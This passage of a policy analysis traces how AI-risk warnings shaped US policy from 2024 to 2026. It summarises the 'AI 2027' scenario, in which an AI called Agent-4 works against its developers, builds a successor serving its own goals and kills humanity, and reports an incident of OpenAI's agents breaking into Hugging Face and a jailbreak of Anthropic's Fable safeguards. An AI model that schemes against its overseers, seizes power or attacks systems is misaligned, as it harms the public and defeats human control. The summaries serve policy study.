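The title refers to using several overlapping controls, so that the failure of one does not expose everybody. Harris and colleagues compared options using "breakout timelines", a term from nuclear policy that here means the time someone would need to train an AI system from scratch to a given level of capability. A control that lengthens this time gives governments longer to respond. The most drastic proposal was to ban training a model with more than a set amount of computing power.

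The Gladstone report's title page carries a disclaimer that its views do not reflect those of the State Department or the US government. Team B's report had a similar note, but newspapers still treated it as a reversal of official policy. Journalists covered the Gladstone report more accurately, though they usually began by mentioning the department. The department's name gave the report more authority than a four-person firm could have given it alone, yet the department did not have to defend any of the proposals.

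The report had no obvious effect on policy. Two measures that resemble parts of its plan came before it. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, the month Gladstone apparently started work, and President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on models trained above a threshold of computing power.

The new regulator is a better test, because no such agency existed in 2024. The nearest equivalent is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and license independent bodies to assess the largest developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July 2026, and it was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or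 seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. California's 2025 law has the same unusual thresholds and much of the same surrounding wording, so it is a much more likely source than the Gladstone report.

The report had little effect partly because it went to the wrong department. The State Department can negotiate with other countries, but only Congress can create a regulatory agency, and the Commerce Department runs the controls on chip exports. A State Department official who agreed with the report could have done little more than pass it on. The plan also called for a new and expensive institution, which governments are slow to approve.

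### The "Right to Warn" letter

Three months after Gladstone published its report, thirteen current and former AI company staff argued in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024) that companies had little obligation to tell governments what they knew about the risks of their systems. Employees could share this information, they wrote, but confidentiality agreements stopped them. Ordinary whistleblower laws offered little help because they protected people who reported illegal acts, and many of the risks were not yet illegal.

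Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and all four current employees signed anonymously. They were afraid because, according to Quartz, OpenAI staff who refused to sign strict confidentiality agreements lost their equity. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that Daniel Kokotajlo refused and risked losing nearly $2 million. The company backed down after press coverage in May 2024. The letter appeared on 4 June, so it can't have caused that concession.

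The signatories addressed their four requests to the companies, so the letter only loosely fits the definition of an insider warning. Legislators then took up the problem without a formal request from anyone. The table compares the signatories' requests with California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, and with the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025.

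| Request to the companies | SB 53 | Grassley's bill |
|---|---|---|
| No agreements against risk-related criticism, and no loss of vested equity because of it | Bans contracts that stop covered employees from reporting to officials or managers; does not mention equity | Employees cannot sign away their protection; does not mention equity |
| A verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent body | Anonymous internal channel at large developers, with reports to directors; a state hotline; no independent body | No such channel |
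| Freedom to raise concerns with the public, the board, regulators or an independent body, while protecting trade secrets | Protects reports to the state Attorney General, federal authorities and managers | Protects reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress and managers |
| No retaliation for publishing confidential information after other processes have failed | No protection | No protection |

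California came closest to granting the request for an anonymous channel. Under the statute, reproduced by FindLaw, a large developer must update the employee every month on its investigation and share reports with its directors every quarter, leaving out any director whom the employee has accused. The signatories had asked for a *verifiably* anonymous channel, which the law does not require. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, anyone who believes in good faith that there is a danger may use the channel, but protection against retaliation requires "reasonable cause", a higher standard, so an employee could use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under this part of the law.

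Neither text protects an employee who warns the public, for example by publishing an essay, though one who privately tells the Attorney General about a danger gets some protection. The signatories had asked for the right to publish confidential information only as a last resort, and said they would use an adequate private process first. Lawmakers granted much of that private process but not the right to publish.

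### Who may report, and about what

SB 53 gives its new protection only to "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Institute for Law & AI thinks this definition could cover anyone who works on information security, or only part of a company's safety team, and a court may have to decide. All employees can still report violations of the law, including false public statements about catastrophic risk by a large developer. Contractors can't rely on either protection, although companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. Amendments listed by the California Assembly removed contractors from the bill and cut the maximum penalty for other violations from $10 million to $1 million.

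The penalty for retaliation is much smaller, at up to $10,000, or about half a percent of what Kokotajlo stood to lose. A lawsuit would worry a company more, because the employee can claim damages and the law shifts the burden of proof. Once the employee shows that a protected report probably contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. The burden of proof matters because the facts are usually in dispute. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she denies. Even in California, such an objection is protected only if it concerns a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law.

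SB 53's definition of danger might not have covered a warning about the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The law covers autonomous cyberattacks, but an employee who foresaw the break-in would have needed reasonable cause to expect harm above the law's threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. That would have been hard to argue about an attack on a site for sharing models. If OpenAI had broken its own published safety framework, the employee would have been safer reporting that.

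Grassley's bill has no such threshold. It covers a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, a standard that has long protected federal employees. That standard would probably have covered the break-in. But the bill defines the violation as a failure to respond appropriately to the danger, so an employee who reported the risk to Congress before managers had time to react might have to show that the managers were already failing to respond.

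California's law, SB 53, is stronger than the federal bill on agreements meant to keep staff silent. Sayidali and colleagues complain that the federal proposals help only after somebody has spoken, because a company could still ask its staff to sign an unenforceable agreement and rely on them not knowing that. The US financial regulator treats imposing such an agreement as a violation in itself, and one of its 2024 cases ended in an $18 million penalty. SB 53 also forbids companies to "make" or "enter into" these agreements, though its small fine weakens the ban.

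### How much the letter changed the law

The letter's main complaint was that the law protected only reports of illegal acts, and the main innovation in both SB 53 and Grassley's bill addresses that gap. Shared wording would be stronger evidence that the letter influenced them, but the key phrase in both texts comes from older whistleblower law.

Proposals to protect AI whistleblowers also had other sources. Center for AI Safety's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* traces SB 53 to a working group that Newsom convened after vetoing a stricter AI bill in 2024. The group's final report recommended whistleblower protection in June 2025, but Senator Scott Wiener had introduced SB 53 that February, largely as a whistleblower bill, so the whistleblower provisions can't have come from the report. In July 2024, anonymous OpenAI staff complained to the federal financial regulator about the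 company's agreements, and Grassley took the matter up with OpenAI. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* later gave the chilling effect of such agreements as a reason for his bill. The letter probably helped define the problem, but the dispute over Kokotajlo's equity had already made it a scandal.

This warning still shaped policy more directly than most insider warnings do. It helped that California could extend its existing labour law, and that protecting employees costs a government very little. Legislators could also vote for the protection without deciding whether the employees were right about extinction.

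### The federal proposals in 2026

Grassley's bill has supporters in both parties, and 22 groups wrote to the chair of the responsible committee to back it, but it has hardly moved. In June 2026, LegisLetter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) still listed the bill's referral to that committee on 15 May 2025 as the latest step. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Sayidali and colleagues considered the AI bill's best chance of a vote.

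Koch runs the AI Whistleblower Initiative, so their article is advocacy, but the gaps it identifies are visible in the texts. The federal bills cover people a company pays, so they leave out unpaid academics and other outside testers, whose access the company can withdraw if they find something inconvenient. A court might also treat the loss of equity in a private company as too speculative to count as retaliation, though one sentence in the bill could settle that. The group's *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) would also protect people who help a colleague make a report.

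A broader House proposal, Obernolte and Trahan's draft Great American AI Act, includes whistleblower protections but could take away some of what California granted. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it would restrict state AI laws for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says this could override state laws on frontier developers. If California's transparency duties were overridden, employees there would have fewer violations to report, even if the labour-law protections survived. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thinks it would do more harm than good unless Congress changes the part on state laws.

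Protecting insiders has been popular but not treated as urgent. On 16 September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to the Senate's leaders, citing "multiple whistleblower accounts" as a reason to regulate AI. Their minimum requirements for a federal law included binding standards and independent audits, but they mentioned whistleblower protection only among other measures that deserved attention. Less than two weeks later, the Senate's bipartisan talks on AI safety had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026).

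## How "Situational Awareness" and "AI 2027" were read in Washington

On 4 June 2024, the day the "Right to Warn" letter appeared, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, released a book-length essay, "Situational Awareness". He wanted the US government to go beyond protecting insiders like him and take charge of building superintelligence. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had signed the letter, and four co-authors published "AI 2027", a scenario they hoped would never come true. Vice President JD Vance said he had read it.

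### The argument of "Situational Awareness"

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024, officially for leaking internal information. According to Fortune (2025), he blames a memo that called the company's security "egregiously insufficient", but OpenAI denies that his security concerns led to his dismissal. Two months later he published "Situational Awareness" as a website and a PDF. Axios (2024) put its length at about 50,000 words. At the same time, he launched a hedge fund to invest in companies that would profit if his forecasts were right.

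Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. The computing power that goes into leading AI models grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, a factor of 3.2. Better algorithms add about as much again. Together that is a tenfold gain each year, or 10,000-fold in four years.
2. Four years of progress took OpenAI's models from the level of a preschooler (GPT-2) to that of a smart high-school student (GPT-4). Another jump of that size, helped by turning chatbots into agents that can carry out tasks, makes artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 "strikingly plausible".
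3. Hundreds of millions of copies of such an AI could then do AI research themselves, fitting a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. The result would be superintelligence by about 2030.
4. Whoever had superintelligence first would have a decisive military advantage, and a lead of a few months might be enough.
5. AI companies guard their secrets so badly that China could simply steal the finished model. Nobody yet knows how to control systems much smarter than people, though he thinks researchers can solve this.
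6. Start-ups can't manage all that, so by 2027 or 2028 the US government will run some kind of AGI project.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's requests in "Situational Awareness" are less clear than his dates. In the chapter *IV. The Project* he calls his main claim "not normative, but descriptive", meaning that he is predicting a government project, not asking for one. But he also writes that an earlier start seems better, and calls the project "the only sane one" of the available options. He wanted the government to lock down the laboratories, prepare key officials and form a coalition of democracies. Other countries would get a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects. He expected an arrangement like the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, not outright nationalisation, and left the details as "a story for another day".

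### The two endings of "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story based on trends, war games, expert feedback and Kokotajlo's time at OpenAI. Scott Alexander, a popular blogger, did much of the writing. The New York Times and Vox covered *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025.

In "AI 2027", a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses AI agents to speed up its own research. China steals one of OpenBrain's models in February 2027 and brings its own researchers together under a rival company, DeepCent. That autumn, OpenBrain's safety staff find signs that their newest system, Agent-4, is working against them. A committee of company and government leaders must decide whether to keep using it, and the story has a separate ending for each choice.

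- Race ending: the committee carries on, because China is close behind. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's goals, people hand it more and more power, and it eventually kills them.
- Slowdown ending: the committee shuts Agent-4 down. The president uses emergency powers to transfer most of the rival American companies' computing power to OpenBrain, and outside researchers help to build an AI that people can control. Humanity survives, but a handful of people hold enormous power.

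"AI 2027" states in a footnote that it is a prediction, not a recommendation, and is not meant to be a self-fulfilling prophecy. Neither ending is a policy that Kokotajlo and his co-authors wanted, so the story warned officials of the dangers without telling them how to respond.

### How the forecasts compare with events

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026), a blog essay that checks Aschenbrenner's forecasts against evidence up to May 2026, concludes that he did much better on technology than on politics. A few weeks later, Edison (2026), in *Situational Awareness*, graded eight major predictions and found three on track, one clearly wrong and the rest open or too early to judge. The table also includes a mathematical result from the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*.

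| Aschenbrenner's forecast in June 2024 | Events by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI outdoes PhDs in raw problem-solving in 2025 or 2026 | Right. The best score on a graduate-level science test rose from 60 to 94 percent, and in July 2026 a model disproved the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture |
| Electricity, more than chips, limits new data centres | Right. Waiting times for large gas turbines reached six years |
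| Openly available models fall a couple of years behind | Wrong. The best ones stayed within months of the leaders |
| Washington asks whether it needs an AGI Manhattan Project around 2026 or 2027 | An advisory commission asked for one in November 2024 |
| The leading laboratories merge into a national effort by 2027 or 2028, and Congress spends trillions | Neither has happened, though there is still time |

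His central forecast of AGI by 2027 still has a year to run.

"AI 2027" slightly overestimated early progress. It predicted that coding agents would score 85 percent on a standard set of programming problems by mid-2025, but the best result by then was about 75 percent. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander says the scenario correctly predicted how quickly coding agents took over in early 2026, and something like the government's dispute with Anthropic over its Fable model. He is assessing his own team's work, but the coding agents did arrive roughly on schedule.

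Around the end of 2025, Kokotajlo moved his expected dates back. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus reported that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, was angry at having been misled. Marcus concluded that national policy rested on a fantasy. The title *AI 2027* had invited this mild backlash. Naming a year made the warning more specific and probably helped get it read, but it also gave critics a date on which to declare it false. They may have done so too early. In *AI 2040*, which announced a new scenario in July 2026, Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, put superintelligence in 2030 if governments do not intervene. A delay of two or three years hardly shows that the danger is imaginary.

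### The commission's Manhattan Project

"Situational Awareness" quickly reached influential readers. Fortune reports that policymakers and national-security officials passed it around, but names none of them. In September 2024, Donald Trump's daughter Ivanka, who held no office, reshared it on social media. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had worked at OpenAI at the same time as Aschenbrenner, told Fortune he expected "some general or national security person" to read it and demand action.

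Five months after the essay came out, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, seemed to do just that. Its annual report of 19 November 2024 made 32 recommendations, the first of which, according to MeriTalk, was that Congress should "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely complained in The Obsolete Newsletter that the commission was calling for a militarised race on "threadbare evidence".

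It is plausible, but not established, that the essay influenced the recommendation. Several writers have mentioned the two together, and the timing and the analogy both fit. However, *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris 2025), a later report from Gladstone AI, says people in Silicon Valley had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years before Aschenbrenner made the idea mainstream. The commission also had its own links to the industry. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir and had co-founded Hill and Valley, a coalition of legislators and technology investors. And because the commission's job is to study competition with China, it already regarded China as a competitor.

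Congress did not set up the programme. In February 2025 Axios (2025) found broad support in both parties for outcompeting China, but little appetite for regulating AI. The closest thing to a Manhattan Project came that November, when President Trump's Genesis Mission order set the Energy Department's national laboratories to work on AI for science. Dubach notes that the order explicitly referred to the Manhattan Project. Again, Aschenbrenner's influence is plausible but unproven. The Energy Department runs laboratories that grew out of the original project, so its officials would have thought of the comparison without him.

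### What Vance said in Rome

The evidence for "AI 2027" is better, because Vice President JD Vance himself said he had read it. On 15 May 2025 The New York Times published an interview with Kokotajlo by its columnist Ross Douthat, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. Later that month Douthat interviewed Vance in Rome, where Vance was leading the US delegation to the new pope's inaugural Mass. Vance had not listened to the podcast with Kokotajlo, but he told Douthat, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on."

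Vance did not give the title of the paper he said he had read, but he almost certainly meant "AI 2027", the subject of Kokotajlo's interview. The vice president is a character in the scenario, which may have made it more interesting to him than most papers on AI.

Douthat then asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance called it a good question and said he didn't know, because if the United States paused and China did not, Americans might find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

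Vance's public position on AI had been clear for months. At a summit in Paris in February, he compared AI to the steam engine and warned that excessive regulation could kill it (Adamson and Madhani, 2025, *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'*). His position was much the same afterwards. In July he appeared at "Winning the AI Race", an event in Washington where the administration presented its AI Action Plan, according to another Fortune report. In a later radio interview, he again stressed staying ahead of China (Blaze Media, *'Full pedal to the metal'*). Perhaps "AI 2027" helped prepare him for Anthropic's Mythos model in 2026, but his remarks in Rome can't establish whether it did.

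Marcus goes further and claims that many of the scenario's talking points turned up in Washington, but he gives no examples to show this influence. People in Washington were, at least, already talking about a race before the scenario was published.

### Did officials keep the race and drop the danger?

People who worry about AI drew opposite conclusions from the Vance interview. Some thought "AI 2027" had failed completely. They argued that if it was meant to make the White House take a pause seriously, it had instead led the vice president to think a pause would benefit China. They blamed the story, in which most of the drama comes from the contest between OpenBrain and DeepCent, and only the American AI ever has a chance of being safe. A casual reader could easily conclude that America must win.

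Others thought the interview was a triumph. US officials had been talking about beating China for more than a decade, and they usually thought of AI as one more technology to lead in. By that standard, it was remarkable for a vice president to hear a question about AI escaping human control and not dismiss it. His worry about China was also reasonable, because a side that paused alone would lose part of its lead.

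The sceptics' best reply was that a policymaker who has to choose between pausing AI development and beating China will always choose to beat China. A document that leaves policymakers with that choice therefore won't persuade them to pause, even if they discuss it politely.

The defenders seem right about the starting point. Vance already believed in the race, so the scenario can't have given him the idea, though it may have made it more vivid. But they give the document too much credit for the discussion of a pause. Douthat raised the subject, and he could have asked the same question of a vice president who had never heard of Kokotajlo. "AI 2027" may have helped persuade Vance to take the question seriously. That would be conceptual uptake, but his answer, "I don't know", is weak evidence for it.

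The broader complaint is that officials adopt the part of a warning that suits them and leave out the part that qualifies it. That complaint requires evidence that they used the warning at all, and the commission may have arrived at the idea of a race on its own. If it did draw on Aschenbrenner, it left out a great deal. He had argued for government control partly because companies in a race might neglect safety, and he wanted a lead over China, part of which the United States could use to solve safety problems.

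The administration's policy also fit poorly with the race that "Situational Awareness" described. "Situational Awareness" had asked rhetorically whether anyone would do the Manhattan Project in the United Arab Emirates. According to Dubach, the administration approved the sale of 70,000 advanced chips to companies there and in Saudi Arabia in November 2025. The next month, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell powerful chips to China if the US government got 25 percent of the revenue. Washington had adopted the paper's vocabulary but rejected much of its advice on security as well as its advice on safety.

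Aschenbrenner made selective reading easy by titling one chapter "The Free World Must Prevail", a claim an official could agree with without reading further. Aaronson feared that people who wanted to accelerate AI at all costs would use the essay whether or not Aschenbrenner agreed with them. Inside the Machine's *Panda vs. Eagle* accepted much of the analysis but argued that cooperation with China would serve the United States better, since AGI might be beyond anyone's control. In *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024), the legal analyst Trent Kannegieter raised a more basic doubt, arguing that the assumptions behind AGI by 2027 needed much more scrutiny before anyone built policy on them.

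The angriest readers were in the AI safety community, which Aschenbrenner had come from. A former OpenAI governance researcher told Fortune that some people there "basically think he sold out". They felt he had turned arguments for caution into a pitch to investors, and his fund, which managed more than $1.5 billion by October 2025, reinforced that view. His defenders saw the fund as proof that he meant what he wrote. He stood to gain from an AI boom, so officials had reason to want corroboration from someone without a financial stake.

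### The Manhattan Project as a model

Aschenbrenner describes the Manhattan Project's slow start and the neglected British report instead of repeating the popular story that Einstein's letter launched the project. In his version, the government moved once most scientists had come to believe that a bomb was close, and he expects a similar consensus to form about AGI.

This account gets the turning point slightly wrong, because Roosevelt acted on a British plan with cost estimates before the American reviewers had finished. Aschenbrenner described a consensus to wait for and left the plan for later. Harris and Harris tried to supply the missing plan in April 2025, after a year of work and more than 100 interviews, but the commission had already made its recommendation.

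The comparison has some merit, because a government with enough money can make a technology arrive sooner. Epoch AI estimated that a national project could bring a training run of 3 × 10²⁹ calculations forward from the end of the decade to the end of 2027. The project would cost a smaller share of the US economy each year than NASA did during the Apollo programme. Pooling the companies' existing computers would alone save about a year.

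The Manhattan Project comparison works less well for keeping the technology away from others. Dubach points out that a bomb needs uranium-235 or plutonium, which governments can guard, whereas anyone who steals an AI model can copy it endlessly. He says this is why the Manhattan Project kept its secrets, but Soviet spies did obtain them. The Americans stayed ahead for a few years because building a bomb also took scarce material and huge factories. A stolen model would need only a data centre, so secrecy would have to work far better than it did in the 1940s.

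Harris and Harris think falling behind China is not the greatest danger at present. Until the laboratories are secure, they write, "there is no lead for us to lose", because whatever an American company achieves may help China first. If they are right, a crash programme that matched the speed of the Manhattan Project but skimped on security could help China pull ahead, which the programme was meant to prevent.

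The Manhattan Project analogy also hides what private companies would have to give up. In 1942 no company was selling atomic bombs, and the government created the project and recruited the scientists itself. An AGI project would have to absorb or bargain with companies that already have the researchers, the computers and millions of customers. A bomb also does not pursue goals of its own, so the Manhattan Project did not face the problem of controlling a system smarter than its makers, which both documents treat as one of the main dangers.

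Aschenbrenner drew on more of nuclear history than the race to build the bomb. He modelled his coalition of democracies on the wartime agreement between Britain and America, and his offer to other countries on the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. But the term "Manhattan Project" refers to the government's secret race, and only a very attentive reader would have connected it with inspections and the later attempts at international control.

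### A plan for the pause

Kokotajlo's group spent the next year writing down what it actually wanted. "AI 2040: Plan A", which it released on 9 July 2026, is a recommendation in the form of another scenario. It contains an answer to the question Vance asked in Rome, namely how the United States could pause without trusting China to do the same. Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains the mechanism:

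1. Very few companies and factories can design or make advanced AI chips, and nearly all are under American or Chinese influence. The two governments jointly control where new chips go.
2. They trace existing chips through sales records and the electricity that big data centres consume. The group estimates that this would find 98.5 percent of them.
3. All these chips go into data centres that the other side can inspect, so that neither can secretly train a more powerful model on them.
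4. That leaves 1.5 percent of the chips, which the plan assumes China hides and uses for a dangerous military AI. The group calculates that this would take more than a decade to produce a runaway advance.

The last step gives the agreement a time limit, partly because treaties tend to break down and better chips and algorithms would eventually let people train a dangerous model on equipment too small to find. According to the Center for AI Safety, the plan is for the two countries to halt the training of new frontier models in 2029, resume under joint rules in 2030, and pause again in 2035, when AIs reach the level of top human experts. Those AIs would then help work out how to make superintelligence safe, and it would arrive in 2040. The paper also describes worse strategies, from sabotaging China's AI programme to racing at full speed, as well as a complete halt.

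The plan is far more specific than either of the earlier documents, but it would also be much harder to carry out. It would require two rival governments to build a new inspection system and hold back their most valuable industry. Semafor's reviewer found that it read "a bit like a fairy tale", with leaders suddenly setting aside politics and greed, and reported that people who favour faster AI development were already attacking it. In *AI 2040*, a forum thread opened by Tremlett (2026), one reader said they had always struggled to understand who such scenarios were for.

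A comment under the group's own announcement raised a more basic objection. The commenter argued that politicians will not connect AI with China in the way the plan requires unless they first accept that superintelligence is coming. But a government that accepted this would probably take over the private companies building it, an option the commenter could not find in the plan. Aschenbrenner had predicted something close to this, and Kokotajlo's group would need a good answer to the objection.

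Kokotajlo thought Washington would probably not listen, but he told Axios, "We think it's still good to recommend what would actually be good." He told Semafor that the aim was careful analysis, and that he hoped people with more political skill would make it persuasive. The group did make some concessions to policymakers. Alexander says it moved the discussion of how to auction off galaxies out of the main text for fear of putting them off.

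Alexander justifies publishing with an argument from the economist Milton Friedman, who thought that real change happens only in a crisis, when people turn to whoever has a plausible plan ready. This is close to Kingdon's account of policy windows. On that view, the reviews of July 2026 matter less than whether anyone in government remembers the plan when a crisis comes.

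## Anthropic's essays and the Mythos demonstration in 2026

Kokotajlo's group had to describe superintelligence in a story because nobody had built it, but Anthropic had a working model to show. In spring 2026 it briefed US officials on Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit flaws in widely used software. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also published long essays that January and June. The US government thus received both written arguments and a demonstration from the same company within five months, and it did far more about the model than about the essays.

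### The January essay

Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology" on 26 January. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summarised it for Washington readers the same day. Kahn's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (2026) recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings.

Amodei imagines 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing somewhere in the world around 2027, and considers what a national security adviser should fear:

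1. The newcomers might have hostile aims of their own.
2. Terrorists or disturbed loners might use them to kill on a huge scale, above all with biological weapons.
3. A dictator, an elected government or a company might use them to seize power.
4. They might put much of the workforce out of a job and concentrate wealth in very few hands.
5. Such rapid progress might have side effects that nobody has foreseen.

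His proposals were mild for dangers of this size. He wanted transparency laws like California's SB 53, a ban on selling advanced chips and chip-making tools to China, mandatory screening of synthetic gene orders, legal limits on AI surveillance, and more progressive taxes. He thought rules written too early would target the wrong things, and that tougher ones should "depend on stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today". He complained that policymakers in Washington had mostly rejected even these proposals.

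Amodei gave cyberattacks one paragraph. He expected AI to make them an unprecedented threat but ranked them below biological weapons, because cyberattacks kill fewer people and defenders have a better chance of keeping up.

### What Mythos Preview could do

To break into a computer, an attacker has to find a flaw in its software and then write an exploit, code that uses the flaw to crash the machine or take it over. Few people can do this well, which has given everyone else some protection. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in video software that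 automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw.

Anthropic limited access to the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar tool. By June these partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

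The company also had to support its claims without helping attackers. It described some flaws that developers had already repaired. For many others, it published a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the full description of the flaw. Nobody can reconstruct the description from the hash, but once Anthropic releases the description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had that description in April. Until then, outsiders have to take Anthropic's word that the flaw is serious.

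### From the first briefings to an executive order

Anthropic told officials about Mythos before it told the public. According to Defense One's *Spy agencies eye new Anthropic AI model that spots cyber flaws* (2026), the company briefed the federal cybersecurity agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models.

Anthropic's relations with the government were terrible at the time. In February the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" because it would not let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The White House told federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's products. A judge had blocked the Pentagon's designation while the case continued, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. The government was punishing Anthropic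 for refusing contract terms, so the dispute doesn't count as backlash against Amodei's January essay, though he had called mass domestic surveillance illegitimate in it.

The first reported reaction came before the announcement. Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026), citing CNBC, describes a call from Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to technology chief executives a week before the release. Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews's Wall Street Journal report, *How Anthropic’s Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* (2026), dates Vance's call to April and lists partly different participants, so there may have been two calls. The Journal reports that Vance, alarmed partly by a White House briefing, told the executives that the new models threatened small-town banks, hospitals and water plants,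 and that "we all need to work together on this".

On 7 April, the day of the announcement, Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell summoned bank chiefs to the Treasury to warn them about Mythos and similar models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Ten days later, Amodei was at the White House. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reports that the administration wanted wider access to the model for itself. By early May, officials had asked Anthropic not to give more organisations access for the time being.

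They were also considering a formal review of new models before release. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) describes one option in which the government would see models first but could not block them. That month Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI review their models before release, as OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to do in 2024, according to The Verge (2026).

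President Trump then scaled back the plan. He was due to sign an order on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and industry leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Earlier drafts had included a request for companies to give 90 days of early access. On 2 June he signed a version that reduced this to 30 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

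The White House's official text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is mostly about defending computers. Agencies had to set up a clearinghouse for finding and repairing software flaws, and design a framework for reviewing models within 60 days. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models the framework covered. Developers of those models could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners". Participation was voluntary for developers, and Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorised compulsory licensing.

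### The June essay

Amodei's second essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, was online by 10 June. In it, he defends his earlier restraint. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law would probably have imposed pointless duties and missed the real risks. Transparency laws, he argues, would collect the evidence needed to write better laws. He thought Mythos had now supplied that evidence, since the model "proves beyond doubt" that AI has strategic consequences for whole nations.

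He therefore asked for a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft. Qualified outsiders would have to test the most powerful models, and the government could block or reverse a release. He thanked the administration for its "incremental" order but feared that early steps like it were at least a year behind the technology. He also left open the possibility of asking for more if AI came to resemble weaponisable nuclear material more than aircraft.

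Amodei asked companies in his January essay to disclose what they do, and in his June essay he proposed letting the government stop them. Within days, the government stopped one company, though not in the way he had proposed.

### The government blocks a model

On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected users and Fable 5, the same underlying model with extra safeguards, to the public. Three days later the government restricted both. It claimed to have found a "jailbreak", a way around some of Fable's safeguards, according to Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*. Officials used export controls, so the executive order's promise not to create a licence requirement didn't stop them. It was the first time a government had forced the suspension of general access to a model, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

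Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes one person familiar with the matter who calls this "a de-facto licensing regime". An official told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration. OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners at the administration's request, Fortune (2026) reported on 27 June. By then the Commerce Department had cleared Mythos 5, and Fable 5 was back by mid-July.

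The White House finished its voluntary framework by the deadline at the start of August and kept it secret (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). On 4 August it showed the document to selected companies. The contents are known only from people briefed on it, mostly as reported by Axios.

| | Amodei's request in June | US government by August |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Every developer above a set amount of computing power | Developers of closed models who volunteer; open models are excluded |
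| Dangers tested | Hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, automated AI research | Hacking, by a classified test; other "national security risks" are undefined |
| Who tests | A government agency or authorised private bodies | Government agencies, with the NSA deciding which models count |
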